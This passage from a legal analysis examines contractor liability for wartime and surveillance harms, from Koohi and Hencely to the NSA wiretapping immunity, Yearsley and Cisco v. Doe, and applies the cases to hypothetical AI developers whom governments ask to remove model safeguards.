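A willing supplier can sometimes claim this protection from liability too. Hercules wanted the Agent Orange contracts and still worked under the act. But the injury must result from complying with the government's order. If an order only required the developer to serve the Air Force before other customers, and the developer separately agreed to remove the filter, the crash would result from that agreement, not from the order.

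Neither developer could expect the government to reimburse it for what it owed the pilot unless the government had expressly promised to. Compulsion did not help Thompson, and it could leave a developer worse off in negotiations. A compelled developer has much less leverage than a willing one, which can refuse to sign until the price covers the risk. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, but here too the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

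## Harm in combat, from Iran Air 655 to the Bagram bombing

The government contractor defense requires a supplier to show what officials approved and what it told them. Some courts blocked claims against contractors for harm in wartime combat without requiring proof of either. They derived this protection from the combatant-activities exception, although that exception does not mention contractors. The Supreme Court cut the protection back sharply in April 2026. The remaining protection will affect any developer whose model helps soldiers choose targets.

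### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, where the U.S. Navy had been protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Minutes after the ship opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from the joint civilian and military airport at Bandar Abbas. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computerized air defense system. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

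Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several companies for designing Aegis badly. Both claims failed in the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges thought that a court could hear the case because the families wanted only money, not supervision of the Navy, but the combatant-activities exception protected the government. Although Congress had not declared war on Iran, the court read "time of war" to include any significant armed conflict with another country that the executive branch had deliberately entered. The exception applied even if the crew had been careless, and would have applied even if the Navy had shot down the airliner on purpose to further a military aim.

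The court gave three reasons for keeping tort law out of combat. Fear of lawsuits might make soldiers cautious when they need to be bold. War hurts so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the few injured by American negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for mistakes they made while defending their own lives.

The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but the court found that the exception protected them too. It reasoned that in wartime encounters nobody owes a duty of reasonable care "to those against whom force is directed". If the Navy owed the passengers no such duty, allowing a suit against the companies that made its weapons would create a duty that Congress had wanted to rule out.

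This protected manufacturers very broadly. The court did not ask whether the Navy had approved the Aegis feature that allegedly misled the crew, or whether the manufacturers had warned anyone about it, so a company that hid a dangerous flaw would apparently have won too. The three reasons also apply better to sailors than to manufacturers. An engineer who tests identification software in an office, years before a battle, is not making decisions under fire, and the prospect of a lawsuit might well lead to better software.

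In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California soon extended *Koohi* to a claim on behalf of American troops. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American A-10 aircraft had fired a Maverick missile that struck a Marine vehicle near the Kuwaiti border and killed six men. Their families alleged a manufacturing defect, which government approval of a design does not normally excuse. They also argued that Hughes had a duty to supply American troops with weapons that worked, regardless of what it owed the enemy.

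The judge dismissed the case. State law gives nothing to the family of a soldier who dies because of a bad order or an enemy bullet, and the judge saw no reason to treat a faulty missile differently. A trial might also require troops to collect evidence on the battlefield and testify about each other's mistakes. The judge also argued that fear of liability could slow production when soldiers urgently need weapons, but conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, all the equipment used in the Gulf War had been made in peacetime.

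### From weapons to interrogators

*Koohi* and *Bentzlin* concerned products, but the military also hires people from contractors. During the Iraq war, it was short of interrogators and interpreters at the Abu Ghraib prison, so it hired interrogators from CACI and interpreters from Titan. Iraqis sued both companies, saying that the companies' employees had abused them or their relatives.

The trial judge dismissed the remaining claims against Titan, whose interpreters worked as "soldiers in all but name", but let those against CACI proceed. The military did not have exclusive control over CACI's interrogators, because they had to report abuse to the company as well as to the Army, and CACI's site manager said he could forbid interrogations that broke company ethics policy.

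In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for both companies. Under their rule, nobody could sue a service contractor over its part in wartime combatant activities if it was integrated into those activities and the military kept command authority over them. They rejected the trial judge's stricter test partly because it would discourage companies from reporting abuse, since a report would count as evidence that the company was in charge.

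The majority acknowledged that this conflict differed from the one in *Boyle*, where the helicopter's manufacturer could not have satisfied both its contract and state law. The judges reasoned that in war, applying state tort law at all conflicts with the policy behind the exception, which they described as "the elimination of tort from the battlefield". A contractor could still be liable if its work was separate from combat, or if its contract specified only the results, because the military would not then be directing how it did the work.

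*Saleh* went well beyond *Koohi*. In *Koohi*, the makers of Aegis had sold equipment to a ship whose crew then fired on a perceived enemy, whereas in *Saleh* the interrogators and interpreters had allegedly abused prisoners themselves. The government had not asked for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and it condemned what happened there and court-martialed several soldiers.

Judge Merrick Garland dissented. He compared the contracts to the air conditioner contract in *Boyle*, which did not conflict with state law. He argued that *Boyle* could not protect a company from liability for violating federal policy, and that Congress knew how to bar private suits when it wanted to.

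The majority replied that the victims and the government had other remedies. The Army could pay detainees under the Foreign Claims Act, and the government could prosecute contractors or enforce its contracts. But by the majority's own account, prosecutors had not charged any of the contractors' employees, and the government had not pursued either company for breach of contract. The Army did pay the lead plaintiff $5,000, even though its investigation suggested that nobody had interrogated or abused him.

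Garland's view seems better. The majority worried that lawsuits would lead courts to second-guess the military, but in a suit over abuse that the military itself condemned, the court mostly has to decide whether the contractor disobeyed. Even so, the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and the Carolinas, adopted the *Saleh* rule in 2014.

### The bombing at Bagram

The Fourth Circuit later applied that rule to Winston Hencely's suit, which went on to reach the Supreme Court. On Veterans Day 2016, Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, saw a man named Ahmad Nayeb walking toward a 5K race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. When Hencely tried to question him, Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely's skull was fractured, and brain injuries left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded he had probably prevented a far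 worse tragedy.

Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked on the base. Under a policy called Afghan First, the military required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the economy and stabilize the government. Officials screened Nayeb, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor Corporation then hired him to work in a vehicle yard. Base policy required Fluor to escort him everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view.

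Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack:

- Its supervisors had a poor understanding of who was supposed to watch Nayeb.
- Fluor did not discipline him adequately for sleeping on the job and leaving his work area without an excuse, although it could have fired him for either.
- Nayeb was able to check out tools that he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb on the base.
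- Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting Nayeb to the exit. On the day of the attack, he went undetected for nearly an hour.

Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligence in supervising Nayeb, giving him access to the tools and keeping him employed. The Fourth Circuit held that federal law displaced these claims, even if Fluor had violated its instructions. It did so despite concluding that a court could decide the claims without judging whether any military decision was reasonable.

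The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the other way on April 22, 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, first noted that no statute barred the suit. The combatant-activities exception does not apply to contractors, and Congress had expressly protected some other companies, such as those that carried out atomic weapons tests. In 2008 the Pentagon had warned contractors not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from claims over their own actions.

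Thomas then explained that *Boyle* did not help Fluor because it protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the plaintiff is suing over. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but according to Hencely it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him have unauthorized tools. Fluor could have followed both its instructions and South Carolina law. Thomas quoted Garland's air conditioner comparison and agreed with it.

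The majority assumed, without deciding, that the government's interest in controlling its battlefield decisions can sometimes displace state law. Even then, state law is displaced only if the contractor's action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and state law would conflict with that decision. A contractor that disobeys the military cannot meet this test. For the same reason, Fluor did not invoke the Yearsley defense, which covers contractors that do what the government validly authorized.

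Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution blocks such suits because it gives Congress and the president the power to wage war. Thomas answered with two cases. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France. He had followed orders, but the orders exceeded the president's authority. In 1852 the Court upheld a judgment against a colonel who had seized a merchant's property during the Mexican-American War. If the Constitution allowed suits against these officers, it seems unlikely to bar every suit against a company.

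### Alito's war-powers dissent

Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and by Justice Kavanaugh, who had been in the majority in *Saleh*. Alito argued that the Constitution gives the federal government exclusive control of war, so state law cannot substantially interfere with how the government wages it. He did not defend the *Saleh* rule.

He saw Afghan First as a military decision to accept some danger at the base in return for long-term benefits. Fluor had said it would try to blame the military for the bombing, so a jury might have to decide whether officials were right to give Nayeb access to the base. Lawyers could question commanders under oath and demand sensitive documents. The court might also have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, because South Carolina generally uses the law of the place where an injury happened.

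Alito also thought Fluor might have to pay for the military's mistakes. Hencely could sue only the company, and as Alito described South Carolina law, the military's share of the blame would not reduce the compensation Fluor owed.

Alito is probably right that the trial will involve military decisions, and the majority said little about how judges should handle that. But his rule would protect a company that, according to the Army, had ignored the Army's security policy. That policy was also a military decision, and Hencely's suit would tend to reinforce it. A stronger objection is that a contractor might have to pay for the government's share of the blame, although it can try to cover that risk by charging more or negotiating an indemnity.

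The majority sent the case back to the lower courts, where Hencely still has to prove his claims.

### What has happened since April

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (August 2026) concludes that *Hencely* also overrides the tests used by the D.C. and Third Circuits. It cites no later ruling that applies the decision, and no prominent one appears to have followed. Congress could restore the lost protection by statute or write a narrower law that covers only contractors following specific government commands.

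For now, the advice comes from law firms. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the change as a move from a categorical rule to an inquiry into the contractor's specific conduct. Robert Wagman, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), advised that a contractor that takes a shortcut must be able to prove that the government directed it to. According to a separate Bracewell notice, Wagman also said that the decision "does not change anything". That may be true for a company with clear written orders, but a company that had relied on *Saleh* has lost a defense that did not require it to prove any order.

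### What is left of *Koohi* for an AI targeting tool

No court appears to have applied *Koohi* or *Hencely* to an AI system, so the answers here are inferences.

The majority in *Hencely* did not discuss *Koohi*, so courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, may keep following *Koohi* until a higher court rules otherwise. In *A Bombshell for Preemption Precedent*, the law firm Bean Kinney expects *Hencely* to bring more scrutiny to service contracts than to equipment contracts. That would make *Koohi* more likely to remain good law, since the case involved equipment, the Aegis system.

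But the reasoning in *Hencely* depends on whose decision the plaintiff is challenging, and that question applies equally to equipment. *Koohi* relieved every weapons supplier of the duty of care, whoever was responsible for the fault. This looks much like the blanket rule the Supreme Court rejected. *Koohi*'s protection for suppliers is most likely to survive where the injury results from a choice the military made.

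Suppose a Navy destroyer in a war zone uses an AI model to label approaching aircraft as hostile, civilian or unknown. The developer has added a safeguard that stops the model from labeling an aircraft hostile unless the radar and a second sensor agree. The destroyer shoots down a charter plane, and the passengers' families sue the developer. The result of the lawsuit should depend on what went wrong.

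**A military decision.** The model labels the plane "unknown", which is correct on the available data. The plane does not answer the radio, and the captain fires. The developer should win because the families are challenging the captain's decision, and it would hardly need any special protection because nothing was wrong with the model. The court in *Koohi* made a similar point in a footnote. If the crew of the *Vincennes* had known that the plane was civilian, the families would have had no negligence claim against the makers of Aegis, since a misidentification would not have caused the deaths.

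**A defect nobody ordered.** The developer installs an update with a bug that makes the model confuse climbing aircraft with diving ones. The model labels the charter plane hostile, and the captain relies on the label. *Koohi* would protect the developer because the Navy deliberately directed force at the plane. *Hencely* suggests the opposite result because nobody in the Navy chose the bug, even though the captain chose to fire. A state law requiring careful testing of updates would not conflict with any order, and the Navy presumably wanted careful testing too.

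The developer could answer that a jury cannot assess the bug without asking whether the captain should have trusted the model. This argument is better than Fluor's, because a captain's decision to fire is much closer to combat than supervising a vehicle yard is. A court might accept it, especially if the Navy had known that the model was unreliable and used it anyway. But if the captain had no reason to doubt the label, the families could accept that the decision to fire was reasonable and still blame the developer for the bug.

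The families would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care under the relevant state's law. A court might hold that a weapons supplier owes no duty to enemy forces, but that would be harder to justify for passengers on a civilian plane, and harder still for American troops, whom the system is supposed to protect. The *Bentzlin* court ruled out a claim on behalf of troops, but it relied heavily on *Koohi*, so its decision is now vulnerable for the same reasons.

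The Navy might decide that waiting for the second sensor takes too long when a missile may be seconds away, and order the developer to disable the safeguard. If the model then mislabels the charter plane on radar data alone, families who argue that the developer should have kept the safeguard are challenging the Navy's own decision. A state law that required the safeguard would contradict the Navy's order, so the developer has a strong argument for protection under *Hencely*. It may also have the government contractor defense.

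*Hencely* does not address whether a contractor must disclose what it knows before it can rely on an order. A developer that hid bad test results might therefore argue that the order alone protects it. A court should probably reject that argument, because the model is equipment and *Boyle*, with its warning element, is therefore the closer precedent. It is also hard to say the Navy chose a danger that the developer hid from it.

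As with the government contractor defense, a vague order to remove "unnecessary constraints" would probably not be enough to protect a developer from liability. It would resemble the Army's instruction that Fluor hire Afghans, which did not authorize the company to leave them unsupervised.

Some developers may also send engineers to run their models alongside troops. Under *Saleh*, working within the Navy's chain of command might have protected the developer from claims over almost anything its engineers did on the destroyer. After *Hencely*, that is not enough. If an engineer set the model's confidence threshold too low, the developer would want proof that an officer ordered that setting. Such an order is easy to record during a planned upgrade but much harder to record during an attack.

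### When the evidence is secret

A developer that cannot use *Hencely* may still avoid a trial, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The privilege gave the judge in *Bentzlin* another reason to dismiss the families' suit. Even confirming or denying that Iraqi jamming had affected the missile would have revealed something about its capabilities.

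A later case is closer to AI targeting. In April 2003 an American Patriot missile shot down an F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His widow sued the manufacturer, Raytheon. She alleged that the Patriot system had mistaken the jet for an enemy missile, that it made such errors alarmingly often, and that Raytheon knew about the problem. Raytheon replied that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and that the operators had not followed procedure.

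The Secretary of the Army then invoked the privilege over the Patriot's software for identifying targets and the battery's rules of engagement. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that the widow could put together a basic case from public information. But Raytheon needed the secret specifications to prove the government contractor defense. The judge read a classified statement from the Secretary in private, decided that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets, and dismissed the case.

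The same could happen to the families in the destroyer example. The model's test results, the data it used and the rules for acting on its labels would probably be classified. The developer could then avoid a trial over a bug that nobody ordered, even though the developer would not be protected under *Hencely*.

But the developer cannot count on this, because only the government can invoke the privilege. The government might decline to do so if it is in a dispute with the developer or wants the public to know that the software was at fault. According to Alito, the government does not invoke the privilege lightly, though it had not ruled out doing so in Hencely's case.

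### Abu Ghraib and claims by foreign victims

Many of the civilians at risk from a targeting tool are foreigners outside the United States, who usually cannot sue the American government. For a while, the Alien Tort Statute gave some of them another way to sue a contractor. The 1789 law lets foreigners bring cases in federal court over torts that violate international law.

Former Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI in Virginia in 2008, making twenty claims under the Alien Tort Statute and state law. Only two reached the jury, both under the statute: conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In November 2024 the jury found CACI liable. It awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict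 in Abu Ghraib Case*.

In March the Fourth Circuit (2026) upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Judge Quattlebaum dissented because he thought the court had no jurisdiction over the claims. In June the Supreme Court supported his view of the statute when it held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under it. The Court left available only claims for three eighteenth-century offenses: violating a promise of safe passage, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

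The three men then argued that their claims corresponded to piracy. They said CACI had pursued profit and committed acts of cruelty without any government's authorization, in a place that no foreign government controlled. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts that the Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. But in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), decided on August 28, Quattlebaum pointed out that piracy means robbery at sea, and the same three judges reversed the verdict and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

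On November 30, 2026, the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). Their lawyers argue that the case meets the conditions *Cisco* left in place. Their task is difficult because the Court wrote in June that the class of cases in which judges may create new claims "is a null set".

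Even a victory would probably not help the families in the destroyer example. The Alien Tort Statute covers violations of international law, and a developer's careless software update would have been unlikely to qualify as one even before *Cisco*. An ordinary negligence or product claim is more realistic, and *Hencely* has made such claims easier to bring against contractors.

Foreign plaintiffs would still face practical problems with those claims. An American court might apply the law of the country where the injury happened, as courts have done with Iraqi and Afghan law in other suits against contractors. The plaintiffs would also need evidence from a war zone about the model's output to the crew, and the government might classify that evidence.

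If a lawsuit is impossible, a voluntary payment may be the only compensation available. The United States paid the estates of the passengers on Iran Air 655 but deliberately admitted no wrongdoing.

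## Warrantless wiretapping and requests that break the law

In most of the cases so far, the government had the legal power to make its request, and someone got hurt afterward. A company can also do what an agency asks and then learn that the request was illegal. American telephone companies ran this risk after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some calls, emails and communications records without warrants. A leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General describes how the agency recruited private companies, which the report identifies only by letter. NSA staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary. Companies A, B and C agreed within days, and A and B were soon sending the agency records of every call on their long-distance and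 international networks.

Between October 2001 and December 2006, the NSA sent five companies 147 letters requesting help. In the first letters, the NSA's director said that the president had authorized the work and that the attorney general had agreed it was legal. Company C, worried about liability, asked in 2003 for the attorney general's written opinion and an order to comply, and received a letter containing both. Company F also asked for a letter from the attorney general but stayed out of the program because it feared liability, according to the NSA's general counsel. Company E's chief executive agreed to supply call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics, but the company's general counsel eventually decided against it.

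These assurances were less reliable than they appeared. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that surveillance law prohibited one part of the program, the bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who communicated with whom). The White House counsel approved the next authorization in place of the attorney general, and the NSA cited the counsel's approval in its letters to the companies. The president ended that collection about two weeks later. A careful lawyer at one of the companies could have noticed that the approver had changed, but could not have learned why from the name alone.

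### Customers sue and Congress steps in

The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In the best-known suit, *Hepting v. AT&T*, residential customers alleged that the government had direct access to nearly all communications passing through the companies' American facilities.

Federal law already protected a company that had acted on a valid court order or a written government certification. But the government claimed the state secrets privilege over whether any company had helped, so a company could not produce the order or certification that would clear it. In *White v. Raytheon*, the same privilege had ended the case in the contractor's favor. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the suits against telephone companies might end the same way, but only after years of litigation, and it feared that this would lead companies to refuse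 lawful requests.

In July 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, a court must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that one of these is true:

1. The company acted under an order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to review surveillance requests.
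2. It acted on a written certification under either of two older laws on wiretapping and communications records.
3. It acted on a directive under one of several surveillance statutes.
4. It helped with a program that the president authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, to detect or prevent terrorist attacks on the United States. It must also have received a written request from the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or that person's deputy, indicating that the president had authorized the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful.
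5. It did not provide the alleged help.

The fourth ground was written for the NSA program. It requires a finding that the activity was lawful, but it does not require the finding to have been correct or specify who must have made it, so the letters citing the White House counsel would apparently count.

Only the attorney general or the deputy attorney general can make the certification, and a judge must accept it unless it lacks substantial evidence. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the evidence in private and cannot reveal which ground applied. Customers who lose may therefore never learn whether their telephone company helped the NSA.

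Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that every claim fell under at least one of the five grounds. He confirmed that the program existed but denied the wider dragnet the customers alleged. The trial judge dismissed the suits in 2009, and in December 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the statute in 33 of them.

The customers argued that the law let the attorney general cancel existing surveillance law case by case, like the presidential line-item veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1998. The court answered that the attorney general was applying a defense Congress had enacted, and that the five grounds for that defense gave him enough guidance. The customers also argued that secret evidence denied them a fair hearing. The court replied that they knew all five possible grounds and had submitted hundreds of pages of public evidence, and that national security justified the remaining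 secrecy.

The court also relied on the customers' freedom to sue the government, writing that Congress "simply limited the universe of responsibility to government defendants". In principle, that moved the risk from the companies to the agency that had asked for their help, but in practice the customers bore most of it. A judge had already dismissed *Jewel v. NSA*, their separate suit against the government, because they had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. The Ninth Circuit revived it on the same day as its *Hepting* ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. But the lower courts rejected it again, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

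### What happened to Qwest

Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that Qwest lost business because it refused to take part in an NSA program. In court filings unsealed in October 2007, he said the NSA had approached Qwest on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. Qwest's top lawyer thought the proposed program was illegal. Nacchio said the government withdrew a $200 million contract after the company refused.

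There is better evidence that Qwest refused an NSA request than that the NSA retaliated. The blog emptywheel concluded from the available filings that nobody disputed that the NSA had asked Qwest to do something the company considered illegal. It was unclear whether Qwest's refusal was the reason it lost the contract, which was part of a project to modernize the NSA's information technology. A government filing unsealed later that month contradicted Nacchio's account of the lost work (Henson, 2007, *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*).

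Nacchio also had a strong motive to make the claim. A jury had convicted him of 19 counts of insider trading for selling Qwest shares before their price fell, and he wanted to show that he had honestly expected secret government contracts to rescue the company's sales. According to LawFuel, he said in 2006 that he had refused a request for call records in late 2001, and he said only in later filings that the pressure came before the September 11 attacks. The two accounts could both be true if the NSA asked twice.

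No jury heard the retaliation claim. According to Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial defense and conviction*, the trial judge ruled it irrelevant to the charges, and Nacchio did not testify, partly because he could not have raised it. The program's details remained redacted in the public filings, and the Inspector General's draft does not name Qwest. Qwest's experience is therefore weak evidence that agencies punish companies for refusing. The draft is better evidence that companies could refuse, because it reports that Company F did not participate.

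### Authority the government does not have

The telephone companies could not count on the Yearsley defense, the usual judge-made protection for contractors that follow government instructions, because it does not cover unlawful requests. The defense is named after a family whose farm lay beside the Missouri River. The government hired a construction company to build dikes that would redirect the river, and the water washed away almost 100 acres of the farm, as everyone had expected.

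In 1940 the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. The government had the legal right to flood the land and had properly passed that authority to its contractor, which did only what it was told. A contractor can still be liable if it exceeds its authority or if the authority "was not validly conferred".

*Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) concerned the first limit. The Navy hired the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald to send recruiting text messages, but only to people who had agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez said he had never agreed and sued under a federal law that restricts automated calls and texts. The Supreme Court held that a contractor does not share the government's immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. For a similar reason, Fluor did not use the Yearsley defense in *Hencely*.

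*GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026) also began with a dispute over what the government had ordered. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Alejandro Menocal, detained there in 2014, sued over a rule that made detainees clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. He also challenged a program that paid them $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. GEO argued that its government contract had authorized and directed both policies. The trial judge found nothing in the contract requiring either policy and rejected the defense.

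GEO appealed without waiting for a trial. The federal appeals courts had split five to three on whether a contractor could do that, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that it could not. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a true immunity spares a defendant from trial whether or not its conduct was lawful. Yearsley is an ordinary defense because it protects a contractor only if the contractor acted lawfully. A contractor that loses on that defense before trial must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal.

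She wrote that the protection ends when a contractor acts "under an illegal authorization", and she did not make this depend on whether the contractor knew it was illegal. A contractor that made an honest mistake about the law would therefore probably still lose the Yearsley defense, though the mistake might help with other parts of the case.

### The price of a late appeal

*Menocal* makes a suit more expensive to defend when the trial judge wrongly rejects the defense. Illinois Lawyer Now's *When Can a Defendant Immediately Appeal a Denied Defense in Federal Court* (2026) points out that the ruling mostly affects timing and bargaining power.

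Suppose an immigration agency uses an AI model to decide which detainees see a doctor first, and detainees who waited too long sue the developer for $20 million. They will win unless the Yearsley defense applies. The trial judge has rejected it, but the developer thinks an appeals court is 70% likely to accept it. A trial would cost the developer $6 million and an appeal $500,000.

If the developer could appeal immediately, it would pay for the appeal and face a 30% chance of also paying for the trial and damages, for an expected cost of $8.3 million. After *Menocal*, it has to go through the trial first, so it would pay for both the trial and the appeal and face a 30% chance of also paying damages, for an expected cost of $12.5 million. The detainees can therefore hold out for a settlement up to $4.2 million higher, although their case is no stronger.

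A developer can still avoid trial if the judge accepts the defense on undisputed facts, so a clear written order matters even more than it did before *Menocal*. A separate certification process sometimes allows an early appeal, but nobody used it in GEO's case, according to the Boca Post's *Supreme Court Blocks Boca Raton's GEO Group Early Appeal* (2026). The telephone companies were in a better position because the 2008 statute expressly allows an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

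### An unlawful use under an any-lawful-use clause

No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer is liable when a government customer uses its model illegally under an any-lawful-use clause, so the answers here are inferences from the telephone and Yearsley cases.

Suppose a federal agency signs a contract with such a clause. At the agency's request, the developer switches off a filter that stops its model from identifying people from their movements. The agency then buys location data from phone apps and uses the model to work out who attended a series of protests. (Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.) A court later holds that the agency needed a warrant. One protester, who lost her job after the agency contacted her employer, sues the developer.

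The clause would not give the developer a Yearsley defense for the search. The clause permits only lawful uses, so the agency went beyond the contract. The developer can therefore fairly say that it never agreed to such a search, but not that the government validly authorized one.

Whether the order to switch off the filter was valid is a separate question. An agency might have good reasons to identify people from their movements, such as finding lost hikers. If the order was general, the developer could argue that it was valid and that the illegal search was the agency's later decision. That argument would probably fail if officials had said they wanted the filter off to identify protesters, because the order would have had an illegal purpose from the start.

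The developer's liability also depends on its own part in the search. The telephone companies allegedly gave the government their customers' communications, which privacy laws required them to protect. A developer whose model runs on the agency's computers may never see the location data, so the protester would first have to find a law that makes supplying the model wrongful. If the developer's engineers ran the searches on its own servers, its position would be much closer to AT&T's.

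The developer's knowledge probably would not matter to the Yearsley defense, but it could decide a negligence claim. The old filter suggests that the developer had foreseen this kind of misuse. A memo from its own lawyer warning that the search was illegal, like the advice Nacchio described at Qwest, would hurt the developer more. A detailed legal opinion from the agency would help by showing that the developer had reason to believe the search was lawful.

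A promise of lawful use is much weaker evidence than such an opinion. The NSA's letters concerned a particular program and cited officials who had approved it, yet the companies still needed an act of Congress to end the lawsuits. An agency that only promises to obey the law has not shown that anyone checked whether it may search the protesters' location data without a warrant.

The promise might give the developer grounds to sue the agency for breach of contract or to stop providing the service. But the protester never signed the contract, so the promise cannot take away her claim. After *Hercules*, the developer should not expect the government to reimburse it for what it pays her unless the contract expressly says so. Without an indemnity, the developer therefore carries the risk that the agency is wrong about the law, even if the agency alone decides which uses are lawful.

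The 2008 statute would probably not protect the developer either. The ground for the NSA program covers only activities that the president authorized by January 17, 2007. The first three grounds remain available, and in 2024 Congress expanded the list of protected companies to include many service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so a developer that hosts its own model might qualify. But it would have to be helping an intelligence agency under a court order, certification or directive of the kinds listed in the statute, and an ordinary procurement contract is none of these.

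A developer with serious doubts about a request might do better to insist on a court order. After newspapers reported on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, one of the agency's telephone partners said it would rather have a court compel it to provide call records than keep relying on the president's authority. The surveillance court issued the first such order in May 2006. A court order would not guarantee immunity for every kind of AI work, but a judge would at least have considered the request before the developer acted on it.

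### Cisco and sales to foreign governments

A developer that helps a foreign government presumably cannot base a Yearsley defense on that government's instructions, because the defense rests on authority from the United States. The 2008 statute covers only help to American intelligence agencies. But the Supreme Court has removed one of the main claims that foreign victims could bring.

In *Cisco v. Doe*, members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that the American technology company Cisco had built part of China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system. According to their complaint, as Justice Sotomayor summarized it in her dissent, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system. Cisco's engineers in California allegedly designed tools to recognize Falun Gong members by their internet activity, and company files allegedly called members "viruses". The plaintiffs said Chinese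 officials used the system to find, arrest and torture thousands of people. No court has tested these claims, because the trial judge dismissed the suit at the start.

The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) sued Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute for aiding and abetting violations of international law. The claim failed because six Supreme Court justices barred new claims under the statute, including claims for helping someone else commit a violation. Justice Barrett reasoned that creating claims is Congress's job, and that suits like this one usually require an American court to judge a foreign government's conduct. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight justices agreed that the act does not cover people who only help the torturer.

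Sotomayor argued that the majority had overruled the Court's own precedent without admitting it. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, goes further, arguing that companies can now help foreign governments violate human rights "free of civil liability". Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. His phrase is too strong, since he also notes that victims can still try state courts and courts abroad. But the ruling weakens victims' bargaining position. The majority noted that few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the Alien Tort Statute, while many more had obtained large settlements.

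Suppose a foreign interior ministry buys a face-recognition model and asks the developer to remove a filter that blocks searches for people by religion. The developer agrees, knowing the ministry jails members of a banned church, and the police use the model to arrest them. Before *Cisco*, the developer's knowledge could have been central to an aiding-and-abetting claim under the Alien Tort Statute. The prisoners would now have to rely on something like a state negligence claim, which an American court might decide under the law of the country that jailed them.

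The ruling also helps companies that work for the American government. CACI (2026), for example, cited it against the Abu Ghraib verdict. Scheffer quotes the law professor Harold Koh, who had warned that a win for Cisco might signal to American companies that they could help their own government build mass surveillance systems without liability. That warning now looks largely right for foreign victims who depend on the Alien Tort Statute. The ruling would not affect the protester if she is an American, because only foreigners can sue under the statute.

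## Anthropic's refusal to lift use restrictions for the Pentagon

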